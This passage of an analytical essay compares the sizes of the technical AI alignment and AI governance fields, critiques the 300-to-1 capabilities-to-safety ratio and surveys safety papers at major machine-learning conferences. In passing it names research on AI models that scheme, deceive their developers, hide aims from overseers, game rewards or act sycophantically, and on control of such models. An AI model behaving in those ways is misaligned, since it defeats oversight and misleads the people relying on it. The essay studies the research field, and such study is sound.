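| Different main aim | −126 (evaluations 100, security 21, forecasting 5) | −40 (Ada Lovelace 15, AI Now 15, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI 5, Cosmos Institute 5) |
| Only partly relevant | none | −71 (three quarters of the 95 at CSET, Leverhulme and the European AI Office) |
| Training, offices, grants and forecasting | −83 (Apart 30, MATS 20, Constellation 18, London Initiative for AI Safety 10, Harvard student team 5) | −35 (Epoch AI 20, Coefficient Giving 15) |
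| No staff of its own | none | −10 (China AI Safety and Development Association) |
| **Narrow total** | **395** | **333** |

Governance is still smaller, but counting all 95 people at the three partly relevant institutions would raise its total to 404, above alignment's. The technical side has doubtful cases too. Apollo Research, with 19 people, tests whether models deceive their developers, and many would call that alignment research. The recount also relies on every remaining organisation's own description of its aims. A list of employers can't show how much of the technical work bears on catastrophic failure.

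A broad recount includes everyone in the tables and people McAleese missed. On the technical side, the corrections for DeepMind and the Berkeley centre add 10 and 8 people respectively. If there are as many independent researchers and students as in 2022, they add another 80, for a total of 702.

The broad count for governance starts with the 500 people in McAleese's text, subtracts the 10 credited to the Chinese association, and adds 43 from the two missing advocacy groups. Academics outside the listed organisations are harder to estimate. In 2022, McAleese found 45 researchers who gave "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar, about 8 of whom worked at none of the listed organisations. By 2025, over 300 researchers gave that interest. If the same share of them work outside the listed organisations, that adds 53 people, for a total of 586.

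There are 1.19 technical workers for each governance worker on the narrow definition, 1.24 in McAleese's tables and 1.20 on the broad definition. Governance therefore has fewer workers as long as the same standard applies to both fields. Defining one field strictly and the other loosely can reverse that ranking or exaggerate the gap. Alignment looks more neglected if a strict count of its researchers (395) is compared with everyone in the non-technical table (489). Comparing everyone in the technical table (604) with a strict count of governance workers (333) makes governance look far more neglected than it does on any consistent definition. This mistake is easy to miss because people tend to know which colleagues in their own field do the work that matters, but accept the other field's numbers without checking them.

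### A few thousand people

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, from 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) says McAleese's total of 1,100 is probably an undercount because it covers only organisations that describe their work as AI safety. Qureshi puts the number of people focused on the most important risks from artificial general intelligence at "a few thousand".

Part of the gap exists because Qureshi defines the problem more broadly, including small groups using AI to seize power, AI-designed weapons, war between great powers and the welfare of AI systems. Someone who studies how to screen orders for synthetic DNA might well belong in that total, but would not appear in McAleese's tables. 80,000 Hours' *Loss of control* repeats the estimate and adds that not everyone counted works on AI systems that might seek power.

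Supporting staff could account for more of it. In 2023, Hilton estimated that about 800 people worked in complementary roles alongside the 400 who worked on the problem directly. At the same ratio, adding 2,200 people in complementary roles to McAleese's 1,100 would give 3,300, or about "a few thousand". But Hilton's estimate of 800 is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from 2 to 2,357, and McAleese's figures probably include some supporting staff.

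Neither article shows how 80,000 Hours reached its estimate or gives separate figures for technical and governance work. The estimate is a reason to think both fields are larger than McAleese found, but it doesn't help us rank them.

### How many people the lists miss

McAleese's 2022 model put the number of technical researchers in 2016 at fewer than 50, but the 2025 version puts it at more than 100. One of McAleese's readers suggested that each new survey adds people who had already been in the field for years, and that the next one will raise the present figure too. Based on past revisions, the reader thought that McAleese was now undercounting by 50 to 100 per cent, which would put the true technical total between about 900 and 1,200.

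McAleese agreed that the longer list of organisations had raised the figures for earlier years, but said that a change in the model had also raised them. The old model assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily to its present size. The new one assumes that each has been its present size since it opened, so it counts 30 safety researchers at DeepMind as far back as 2010. Another reader, who remembered at most 30 people in the field in 2015, said the new figure of about 50 for that year was too high, and McAleese agreed.

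The change of method explains the whole revision to the 2016 figure. The 2025 table lists ten groups founded in 2016 or earlier, which now have 108 staff in total. Under the old assumption of steady growth, those groups would have had about 33 people in 2016. The longer list alone therefore does not raise the 2016 figure above the old one, and the revision is not evidence that McAleese is undercounting today.

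Comparing the two sets of tables gives a better test, because it shows which organisations existed in 2022 but were missing from the 2022 tables. Thirteen technical organisations, all founded in 2021 or earlier, were missing, and they had 96 people in 2025. Ten non-technical organisations were also missing, with 107 people in 2025. Three of those ten (Ada Lovelace, AI Now and the Stanford institute) would not have met the 2022 definition anyway, and the other seven had 72 people.

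These omissions equal 35% of the 2022 total for technical work and 84% of the total for governance. Both figures overstate what McAleese missed, since most of the groups presumably had fewer people in 2022, and some of the technical researchers were already counted under "other". Still, the omissions are much larger in governance relative to the size of the field. Some of the apparent growth in governance between the two counts, from 86 people to 489, therefore came from using a longer list of groups.

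If the 2025 tables missed people in the same proportions as in 2022, the true totals would be about 810 in technical work and 900 in governance, and alignment would be the more neglected field. The proportions have probably changed, because McAleese's non-technical list grew from 12 named organisations to 45 and now covers the obvious omissions. But alignment could still be the more neglected field even if the two undercounts differ by less than they did in 2022. If the true technical total is 1.5 times McAleese's figure, the two fields are the same size when the true governance total is 1.85 times the listed figure.

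The people most likely to be missing from the count are hard to find by McAleese's method. The missing technical researchers are company employees and academics, whose names at least appear on papers. Many of those missing from governance are civil servants and legislative aides who spend part of their time on advanced AI and publish nothing under their own names.

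## Does the ratio of capabilities to alignment researchers show neglect?

In a 2023 post, Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated that the world had at least 100,000 machine-learning researchers and about 300 people working full time on technical AI safety. People almost immediately began using the resulting ratio, roughly 300 to 1, to recruit safety researchers. One reader of the post urged anyone not yet involved to apply for funding, since nobody else was coming to help. The ratio is good evidence that far fewer people are trying to make AI safe than are building it, but it is a poor guide to how much one more safety researcher would achieve.

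Aschenbrenner assumes that safety has to keep pace with capability, and concludes from the numbers of researchers that much more effort would pay off. Reading the research alarmed him more than the numbers did, because so little of it came with a plan that might work within five years.

### Who is in the 100,000

The figure of 300 alignment researchers comes from McAleese's 2022 count, which Aschenbrenner thought plausible on a generous definition. Aschenbrenner reached the figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers by guessing that the whole field was at least three times larger than the 30,000 people who attended the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning. Using attendance alone would give a ratio of 100 to 1.

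The two counts also use different criteria. The 100,000 capabilities researchers include people who train networks to spot crop disease, although that work does nothing to make the most advanced systems more capable. Academics who study robustness in ordinary computer science departments are probably also counted there rather than among the 300 alignment researchers. Both choices inflate the ratio, while leaving out the engineers who design AI chips and build data centres lowers it.

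Counts inside the companies give much smaller ratios. Aschenbrenner put OpenAI's team for scalable alignment (aligning systems too capable for people to supervise) at about 7, in a company of about 400. The guesses for DeepMind were 10 to 20 people out of more than 1,000, and for Anthropic 20 to 30 out of slightly more than 100. In total, that is 37 to 57 people out of about 1,500.

Olson made the same kind of comparison in a March 2026 tally of company staff, which Olson called a rough estimate. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of Olson's column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full time on safety.

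| Figures | Safety side | Other side | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, one conference | 300 technical safety researchers | 30,000 attendees | 100 to 1 |
| Aschenbrenner, whole field | 300 technical safety researchers | 100,000 machine-learning researchers | 333 to 1 |
| The same, with McAleese's 2025 count | 600 technical safety researchers | 100,000 machine-learning researchers | 167 to 1 |
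| Aschenbrenner, three companies | 37 to 57 alignment staff | 1,500 employees | 26 to 41 to 1 |
| Olson, four companies | 373 safety staff | 11,000 employees | about 30 to 1 |

The last two rows are probably similar by coincidence, since Olson counts a broader group as safety staff. Mentat points out that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy and trust-and-safety work are different jobs. Mentat also gives about 200 safety staff for OpenAI and two or three for xAI. McAleese lists 15 people at OpenAI. That thirteenfold difference is too large to plausibly be a counting error, so the two must be counting different jobs.

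Olson's 11,000 is not a count of capabilities researchers either. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI in March 2026. Sales and related work was the largest category at both, with 31% and 28%. Postings show hiring plans rather than current staff, and DeepMind leaves selling to the rest of Google, so researchers are presumably a larger share of its staff. If a tenth of the 11,000 did research, including all 373 safety staff, there would be about two other researchers for each safety researcher. If a third did, there would be about nine.

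Comparing funding gives a ratio close to Aschenbrenner's. Fox's upper limit for technical safety funding is about 0.3% of the venture capital in AI start-ups, which implies a ratio of roughly 330 to 1. But venture capital is a poor measure of capabilities research, because it also paid for sales teams and office leases, and the total omits what Google and other large firms spent from their own revenue.

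There could therefore be anywhere from a handful to several hundred people advancing capabilities for each person working on safety. In nearly every version of the ratio, capabilities workers well outnumber safety workers, which is enough for this stage of Aschenbrenner's argument.

### Keeping pace with capability

Aschenbrenner never quite states that safety research has to keep pace with capabilities, but comparing the number of researchers in each has little point without that assumption. The assumption rests on his worry that human supervision of AI will fail, a failure that each advance in capabilities brings closer.

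*Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a toy model of this from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Safety research extends the range of capability that developers can handle safely, while general AI research makes the most capable systems more capable. Danger begins when those systems exceed the safe range. The paper argues that racing makes this more likely because developers spend less time at each level of capability. That leaves less time for safety research, much of which consists of evaluating existing systems.

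Keeping pace in this sense depends on how far each kind of research has progressed, which may not match how many people do it. A reader of Aschenbrenner's post thought alignment was harder because a capabilities researcher needs only one method that works, while alignment researchers must find every way a system could fail. If so, even having as many alignment researchers as capabilities researchers might not be enough.

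A small field may also be able to keep up with a large one. Cotton-Barratt describes work by Nicholas Rescher, who found that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar pattern. Logarithmic returns would produce this pattern, and with such returns a field's yearly progress depends on how fast it grows, not on its size. If alignment and capabilities both grew by 20% a year, the ratio between them would stay at 300 to 1, and which made more progress would depend on how much each field achieved per doubling.

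That yield is the central unknown in Gan (2026). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* presents an economic model of a company that divides its computing power between capabilities research (50%), safety research (5%) and customers (45%). Capabilities research therefore gets ten times as much as safety research, but Gan chose these shares for illustration and did not measure them at any company. In the scenario, AI would take 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, and a regulator can accept a delay of up to 12 months. The regulator also sets a ceiling on the hazard, the monthly chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Without any safety research, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling.

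If safety research is as productive as Gan estimated from one group's judgements of the risk, it needs at least 17 of the 30 months available to reduce the hazard that far, even with all the computing power. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive as that estimate, no policy can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. The company's usual split is 10 to 1 whether or not both can be met. As Gan says, nobody has measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so nobody knows what ratio would be enough.

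Many of the people in Aschenbrenner's 100,000 think safety gets too little attention. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Of these, 72% wanted safety research to have more priority. This is some support for shifting effort toward safety, though not for any particular ratio. It also suggests that the 100,000 can be seen as a supply of future alignment researchers, a view Aschenbrenner shared.

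### What one more researcher adds

Aschenbrenner's case that extra effort would pay off rests partly on how little effort has gone into alignment so far. Aschenbrenner argued that all of it would not have been enough to build GPT-4, so slow progress is hardly evidence that the problem is insoluble. This is a sound reply to someone who thinks alignment is hopeless, but it depends on the size of the alignment field, not on the number of capabilities researchers.

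The number of capabilities researchers might also matter by changing how much time alignment research has. Suppose alignment is a fixed problem that needs an unknown amount of work before dangerous systems arrive. Under logarithmic returns, the chance of success is again a + k ln R, where R is now the total researcher-years of alignment work done by then. Capabilities researchers affect this chance only by making those systems arrive sooner.

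Suppose alignment researchers have already put in 1,500 researcher-years and 300 of them will continue until the deadline. R, the total by the deadline, will be 4,500 if the deadline is ten years away and 3,000 if it is five. With k at 0.07, or about 5 percentage points for each doubling, the earlier deadline lowers the chance of success by about 3 points. It also makes an extra researcher-year worth 50% more, because it is added to a smaller total. But a recruit who stays to the end contributes five years instead of ten, so their total contribution is worth a quarter less. A bigger capabilities effort that brings the deadline forward can therefore raise the value of an extra researcher-year while lowering the value of an extra recruit.

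Halving the time would probably take far more than twice the capabilities effort. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of the computing power used, so doubling the speed takes four times the computing power. Extra time also has a drawback. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that slower progress means more months at each level of capability, which increases any risk from having such systems in use.

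A model that takes the idea of keeping pace literally makes success depend on the ratio itself. Write s for safety effort and c for capabilities effort:

chance of success = a + k ln(s/c) = a + k ln s − k ln c

The slope with respect to s is k/s, which does not depend on c. The table keeps k at 0.07 and sets a so that the top row has a 40% chance of success.

| Safety (s) | Capabilities (c) | Ratio | Chance of success | Gain from one more safety researcher |
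|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10,000 | 33 to 1 | 40% | 0.023 points |
| 300 | 100,000 | 333 to 1 | 24% | 0.023 points |
| 3,000 | 1,000,000 | 333 to 1 | 24% | 0.0023 points |

In this model, a tenfold increase in capabilities researchers makes the world much more dangerous but doesn't change the value of adding another safety researcher. If the number of safety researchers also grows tenfold, the danger returns to its original level and the value of adding another falls by 90%. McAleese's count of technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so in this model the value of adding another halved, regardless of how the ratio changed.

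The cancellation depends on the logarithm. If each side's chance of winning is simply its share of the total effort, as in some models of political contests, a larger c makes a recruit to the smaller side less valuable. Gan's formulas give a third answer, in which the effect depends on how likely catastrophe already is. Safety knowledge there reduces every later hazard by the same proportion, so an advance removes more hazard when there is more to remove. If H is the hazard summed over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), and a 1% cut in H lowers it by about 0.01 × H × e^(−H). That is about 0.09 percentage points when the probability starts at 10%, 0.35 points at 75%, and 0.05 points at 99%. More capable and more dangerous systems therefore raise the value of a given advance in safety until the probability reaches about 63%, and lower it after that because catastrophe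 is likely with or without the advance.

Aschenbrenner's own economics work uses a multiplicative hazard of this kind, which rises with consumption and falls as society devotes more to safety. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes that formula and substitutes more cautious ones. In one of them, the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so exponential growth raises it by the same amount each year. The models differ in how much capability affects the value of safety work, and there are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate the right curve.

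The ratio does support one conclusion, that a typical new alignment researcher is unlikely to do net harm by accidentally advancing capabilities. Some people worry about this spillover, but a reader of Aschenbrenner's post replied that one more person among 100,000 would make little difference. The logarithmic race model supports that reply. In the model, one more unit of capabilities effort does harm of k/c, which is 1/333 of the good done by a unit of safety effort, so a recruit of average productivity would do net harm only if more than 99.7% of their work advanced capabilities. But some alignment work may affect capabilities much more than average. Training on human ratings, which the leading companies were all using to align their chatbots, may have helped capabilities far more than a typical researcher's output does.

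All these formulas also assume that the recruit can find a place to work. Aschenbrenner wrote that OpenAI wanted to hire more alignment researchers but that few good ones existed. One reader had applied to DeepMind's alignment team and found that it had a small, fixed number of posts. Another had left a technology job a year and a half earlier and was struggling to get funding. When posts are scarce, the field's small size is a reason to fund more posts, but a weaker reason for any one person to apply.

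### Apollo, CERN and Newton

Some readers have compared alignment with past scientific projects instead of with capabilities research. One commenter on McAleese's 2025 count compared it with the number of people working on climate change. Another replied that almost any comparison was possible, since the Apollo programme involved about 400,000 people while Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. The second commenter thought the following projects were more similar to alignment research, and gave figures that ChatGPT had found by searching the web.

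| Project | Approximate staff |
|---|---|
| Human genome project | 3,000 researchers |
| CERN and its Large Hadron Collider | 3,000 researchers on site, 15,000 collaborators elsewhere |
| ITER fusion experiment | 2,000 engineers and scientists, 5,000 staff in all |
| Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine | 2,000 researchers, 3,000 in manufacturing and logistics |

The commenter concluded that a few thousand talented and focused people can make progress on a major technical problem. Someone warned in reply that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

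The comparison shows that 600 people is small for a large technical project, and that alignment would not need anything like 100,000 to match the size of one. It can't show that 3,000 would be enough, because most of the projects on the list are there because they succeeded. The exception, ITER, has been under way since 2006. The projects also had goals that managers could divide up, as those on the genome project did among about 20 centres, while alignment researchers still disagree about what a solution would look like.

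In *Two reasons we might be closer to solving alignment than it seems*, Woods and Ace (2022) suggested a much larger target, probably tens of thousands of people working for several decades. They estimated that the technical field had about 150 people at the time, and found this encouraging because so small a group could hardly have exhausted the possibilities. One reader replied that companies facing a hard technical problem assign their best people to it rather than 10,000 people, and that groups of 20 often outdo groups of thousands. Senior alignment researchers were already complaining that newcomers took up their time and made it harder to think, and this reader could see almost no research agenda less than five years old. Woods answered that 10,000 people could work in hundreds of separate organisations, and that it would be very surprising if 150 happened to be the best number. The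 reader expected a large field to become conformist however it was organised, because most newcomers want mentors and a community.

Woods is probably right that 150 was too few, but the objection applies more to the next recruit than to the final size of the field. If experienced researchers can guide only a limited number of people, the value of a recruit falls faster than 1/s until the field trains more experienced researchers. A comparison with CERN can't show whether this is happening.

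### A ratio for governance

The simplest ratio for governance uses the same 100,000 machine-learning researchers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives round totals of 600 people in technical safety and 500 in governance, so there are 167 machine-learning researchers for each person in technical safety and 200 for each person in governance. Governance looks more neglected by a factor of 1.2, but this is just 600 divided by 500. Any number used for both fields cancels out, so the comparison depends only on their headcounts.

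Almost any result is possible, depending on who is counted on each side of the ratio. Olson's figures give about 30 company employees for each member of safety staff. Dividing the same 11,000 employees by everyone in McAleese's non-technical table gives 22 to 1, which makes alignment look more neglected. Counting only the government staff in that table (50 at the European AI Office, 25 at Britain's AI Security Institute and 10 at the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation) gives about 130 to 1, which makes governance look much more neglected.

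It is also less clear that governance has to keep pace with the number of researchers. The same statute can bind a company of 400 people or 4,000. Inspectors do need to keep up with the systems they inspect, so the argument applies better to enforcement than to drafting laws. It would be more natural to compare the number of campaigners with the number of opponents of regulation, such as industry lobbyists.

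Aschenbrenner unusually classed the Alignment Research Center's tests of dangerous capabilities as governance, because they buy time but don't solve the technical problem. McAleese counts evaluators as technical. Moving all 100 of them to governance would swap McAleese's round totals, leaving about 500 people in technical work and 600 in governance. The ratios to the 100,000 would become 200 to 1 for technical work and 167 to 1 for governance, so reclassifying the evaluators would be enough to make alignment the more neglected field.

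## How much technical safety research targets catastrophic failure?

Published papers show what safety researchers work on, which a headcount doesn't. They also include work by academics who study safety in ordinary computer science departments, whom headcounts miss. Safety papers have become common at the main machine-learning conferences, but only about 15% of them are in areas that mainly concern catastrophic failure. Roughly another 70% are in areas such as interpretability, where only some papers concern catastrophic failure.

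### Safety papers at the main conferences

In 2026, researchers surveyed all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. They used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale. The researchers published their prompts and the model's reasoning for every safety paper.

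| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The biggest jump came in 2024, when the number of accepted papers rose by 35% and the number of safety papers more than tripled. NeurIPS 2026 came too late for the survey. Including it would raise the 2026 count but probably wouldn't change the percentage much, because the three conferences have similar shares of safety papers.

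Labelling mistakes by the language model can't explain much of the growth unless it now makes them far more often. It labelled nine of the 2,701 papers from 2019 as safety papers, so even if all nine labels were wrong, only 0.33% of that year's papers were false positives. At that rate, about 40 of the 999 papers it labelled as safety papers in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may be higher in recent years, because many more ordinary papers now describe how language models behave.

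The survey leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. It also has no score for relevance to existential risk. The group wanted to add one, but found that language models judge such relevance poorly and that people sometimes disagree about it.

### What the papers study

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 1,698 (73%) are on interpretability, alignment training, adversarial robustness or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Another 34 are on scheming and deception, which covers models that hide their aims from the people overseeing them. The table groups the subdomains by how often their papers are likely to concern catastrophic failure, which is a rough judgement based on the subdomains' names.

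| Concern with catastrophic failure | Subdomains (papers) | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Scalable oversight (164), dangerous-capability evaluations (55), monitoring (53), scheming and deception (34), agent foundations (27), control (9), model organisms (5), biological risk (3) | 350 | 15% |
| Depends on the paper | Interpretability (657), alignment training (457), red-teaming (286), safeguards (199), multi-agent safety (45) | 1,644 | 71% |
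| Seldom, or not technical | Adversarial robustness (298), policy and governance (26), strategy and forecasting (8), AI welfare (2) | 334 | 14% |

Scalable oversight means supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Control researchers look for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. Model organisms are models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the result.

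The share of safety papers about catastrophic failure could therefore be from 15% to 86%, depending mainly on whether interpretability and alignment training papers are counted. One interpretability paper might test a way to catch a model lying, while another might explain how a small network adds numbers. Alignment training includes attempts to keep a model honest when nobody can check its answers, but also changes that make a chatbot more pleasant to use.

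The low figures for scheming and control probably understate the work on those problems. Each paper is counted under only one subdomain, so a paper that uses interpretability to expose a deceptive model may count only as interpretability. Researchers in the newest areas may also publish more of their work outside the conferences.

A paper on a relevant subject can still reveal little about catastrophe if it reports only average results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment researchers must show that certain failures will not happen at all, so a system that passes 99.9% of tests may still be unsafe. Navaie's pilot study of ten alignment papers found that four reported worst-case or adversarial results and none cited an independent check of its central claim. Only one person reviewed the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share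 reporting such results could be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

### A bigger field or a broader label

The group that surveyed the conferences also searched each safety paper's affiliations and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a match, compared with 150 (16%) of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose text the group could retrieve. The group thinks it missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would only raise the 2026 share to about 17%.

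One interpretation is that technical safety is no longer a small field. The other 804 papers presumably came from universities and companies that most lists of safety organisations omit. If each paper took half a person-year, they represent the work of about 400 full-time researchers. Adding them to the 600 in McAleese's 2025 count would give about 1,000 people in technical safety, twice the number McAleese found in governance.

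The other interpretation is that researchers now use the word "safety" for more kinds of work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) describes three ways this can happen. People tend to assume that anything from a safety team or a famous safety researcher is safety research. Companies may present gains in capability as gains in safety, especially under pressure from regulators or the public. Researchers applying for safety grants have a reason to describe their work as safety research. A language model given only titles and abstracts will probably classify such work as safety research.

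A broader label can't explain all the growth. Papers linked to an organisation or funder on the list rose from 0.2% of all accepted papers in 2019 to 1.3% in 2026, although the 2019 figure is based on only five papers. Much of the research on alignment training is also new, since few language models took instructions from users in 2019. But companies need that research to sell chatbots, and would fund much of it even if nobody worried about catastrophe. So the field has grown, but many of the people who joined it may have aims other than preventing catastrophe.

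### The 2% figure

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, gives a much lower share. It reports that about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, were related to AI safety.

Most of the difference from 8.3% comes from the dates covered. Safety papers made up 0.9% of those accepted at the three conferences from 2019 to 2023, about half of ETO's share for roughly the same period. ETO's share also appears higher in more recent data. ETO found 11,829 safety articles with American authors from 2019 to 2024, which it put at 21% of the world total, implying about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says that nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine make up roughly 10% of AI research. Safety's share would then be close to 3%, compared with 1.9% at the conferences over the same years.

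ETO defines AI safety research very broadly, including security and related concerns. *How we define AI safety tools* explains that ETO had to write its own definition because the field had no leading journal, no category in the main research repositories and no accepted standard. Robert Bosch, which makes car parts, is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, presumably because the definition includes self-driving vehicles. ETO identifies safety articles with a machine-learning classifier, which sometimes produces false positives, and counts only articles with English titles and abstracts.

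The 45,000 articles are a poor guide to how many people work on alignment. They amount to 7,500 a year, at a time when McAleese found fewer than 300 technical safety researchers. Most of the people who wrote the articles must have been working on something McAleese would not have counted.

### From papers to people

A quality-adjusted headcount corrects for some of these differences. It multiplies the number of people by four factors:

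adjusted headcount = people × relevance × additionality × (1 − capabilities offset) × skill

Relevance is the share of the work that bears on catastrophic failure. Additionality is the share of that relevant work that companies would not have done anyway for commercial reasons. The capabilities offset is the fraction of the work's benefit that is lost because the work also makes AI systems more capable. Skill is measured relative to a typical researcher in the field.

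The grouping of conference papers is a rough guide to relevance. There is also some evidence on the other three factors, but nobody has measured any of them directly.

### Work that companies would do anyway

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers as safety and reliability research. Adjusted for each institution's share of the authors, this research made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. These shares are higher than those at the conferences partly because the category includes reliability, bias and policy.

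The companies concentrated on aligning models and testing them before release, while universities did most of the research on ethics and bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation or persuasion. Strauss and colleagues blame this pattern on commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts existential risk first. A donor worried about catastrophe might welcome that philosophy. Counting papers can't separate the two influences, because research on making a model follow instructions serves both commercial goals and efforts to reduce existential risk.

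Their data also include few papers on some behaviours that could matter for catastrophe. A search for terms including sycophancy, persuasion and reward hacking (scoring highly in training in a way the developers did not intend) found the equivalent of 22 papers out of 5,105, or 0.4%. This would miss any papers that used other terms.

To study what companies would do anyway, Ren and colleagues examined which safety scores improve as models become more capable. They tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and combined the results into a single score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was 71%. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. In the table, a higher score on any benchmark means greater safety.

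| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages (used in research on scalable oversight) | 89% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| GCG | Resists automatically generated jailbreaks | −28% |
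| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so several safety benchmarks seemed to measure capability about as well as the capability benchmarks did. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, they advised safety researchers to work on problems that greater capability does not solve, and to leave the rest to capabilities researchers.

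A high correlation suggests that companies will raise a safety score as they make models more capable, but they may not solve the problem the score is meant to measure. A model could score well on TruthfulQA and still deceive people in situations the benchmark never tests. Correlations can also change. Ren and colleagues noted that truthfulness had been less closely tied to capability in weaker models, and thought the same might happen with sycophancy. They did not study interpretability, the largest subdomain at the conferences, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

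Later studies of newer models have made this less clear. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that those meant to measure the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. The rankings from one widely reported bias test were closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests.

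*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the link with capability can depend on how a benchmark is scored. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. Its scores correlated with general knowledge at 0.71 when safe and unsafe records counted equally, but at only 0.16 when safe records alone counted. On R-Judge's official scoring, a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models tested. Wang and colleagues also saw an apparent trade-off between two benchmarks when they tested seven models, but it disappeared when they tested 18. Ren and colleagues' sample of 26 models is larger, but still small for estimating a correlation precisely.

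Whether to discount commercially motivated work at all depends on how the analyst defines the problem, because R and I must cover the same problem. R should include this work if the problem is alignment as a whole, and exclude it only if the problem is the part of alignment that companies would leave unsolved.

### Spillover and skill

For most safety papers, any harm from advancing capabilities probably cancels little of the safety benefit. In the logarithmic race model in the previous section, a unit of ordinary capabilities work does only 1/333 as much harm as a unit of safety work does good. The exceptions are methods that every company adopts. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations and helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. Strauss and colleagues found that the paper was missing from their data, although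 it had more citations than all of Anthropic's papers in their sample combined.

That paper also shows why citations are a doubtful measure of skill. In its sample, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Weighting papers by citations would count the average company paper about three and a half times as much as the average university paper, partly because companies publish research with commercial uses. A company paper could then receive a high weight for skill but low weights for additionality and capabilities.

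Expert opinion is the obvious alternative. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers rated 135 research proposals written by a language model, with four researchers rating each. Working alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, researchers who had not been in the same discussion agreed 68% of the time, counting only judgements made with strong confidence.

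The final benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which one scored at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Estimated agreement was 77% across those pairs and 83% on the 50 where another researcher had rated both proposals.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how accurate each researcher was. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each of two researchers independently identifies it with probability q. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

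agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 53% implies that q is about 0.62, and agreement of 68% implies 0.80. A single researcher's first opinion is therefore weak evidence, while a confident opinion after discussion is much stronger.

The proposals may have been unusually hard to rank, because a language model wrote all of them and the weaker ones had already been removed. The researchers also had little time, about ten minutes per proposal including discussion, according to a calculation by a reader of *TASTE*. But the researchers all came from two organisations, so agreement across the whole field might be lower.

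Baig and colleagues attributed 17% of disagreements to a researcher misreading the proposal, and errors like that would average out over hundreds of papers. They attributed another 23% to different expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to different views of how much importance, tractability and novelty should count. Errors of this kind don't average out, because someone who doubts that interpretability will help against catastrophe will mark down nearly all 657 interpretability papers.

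Using a language model to fill in the missing scores would probably not help yet, because the best model Baig and colleagues tested matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

### A worked example

Suppose technical safety has 1,000 full-time researchers: the 600 in McAleese's count and 400 others whose papers have no visible link to a safety organisation. Each weight below is an assumption, with low and high values in brackets.

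| Factor | 600 listed researchers | 400 other researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) | 0.2 (0.05 to 0.5) |
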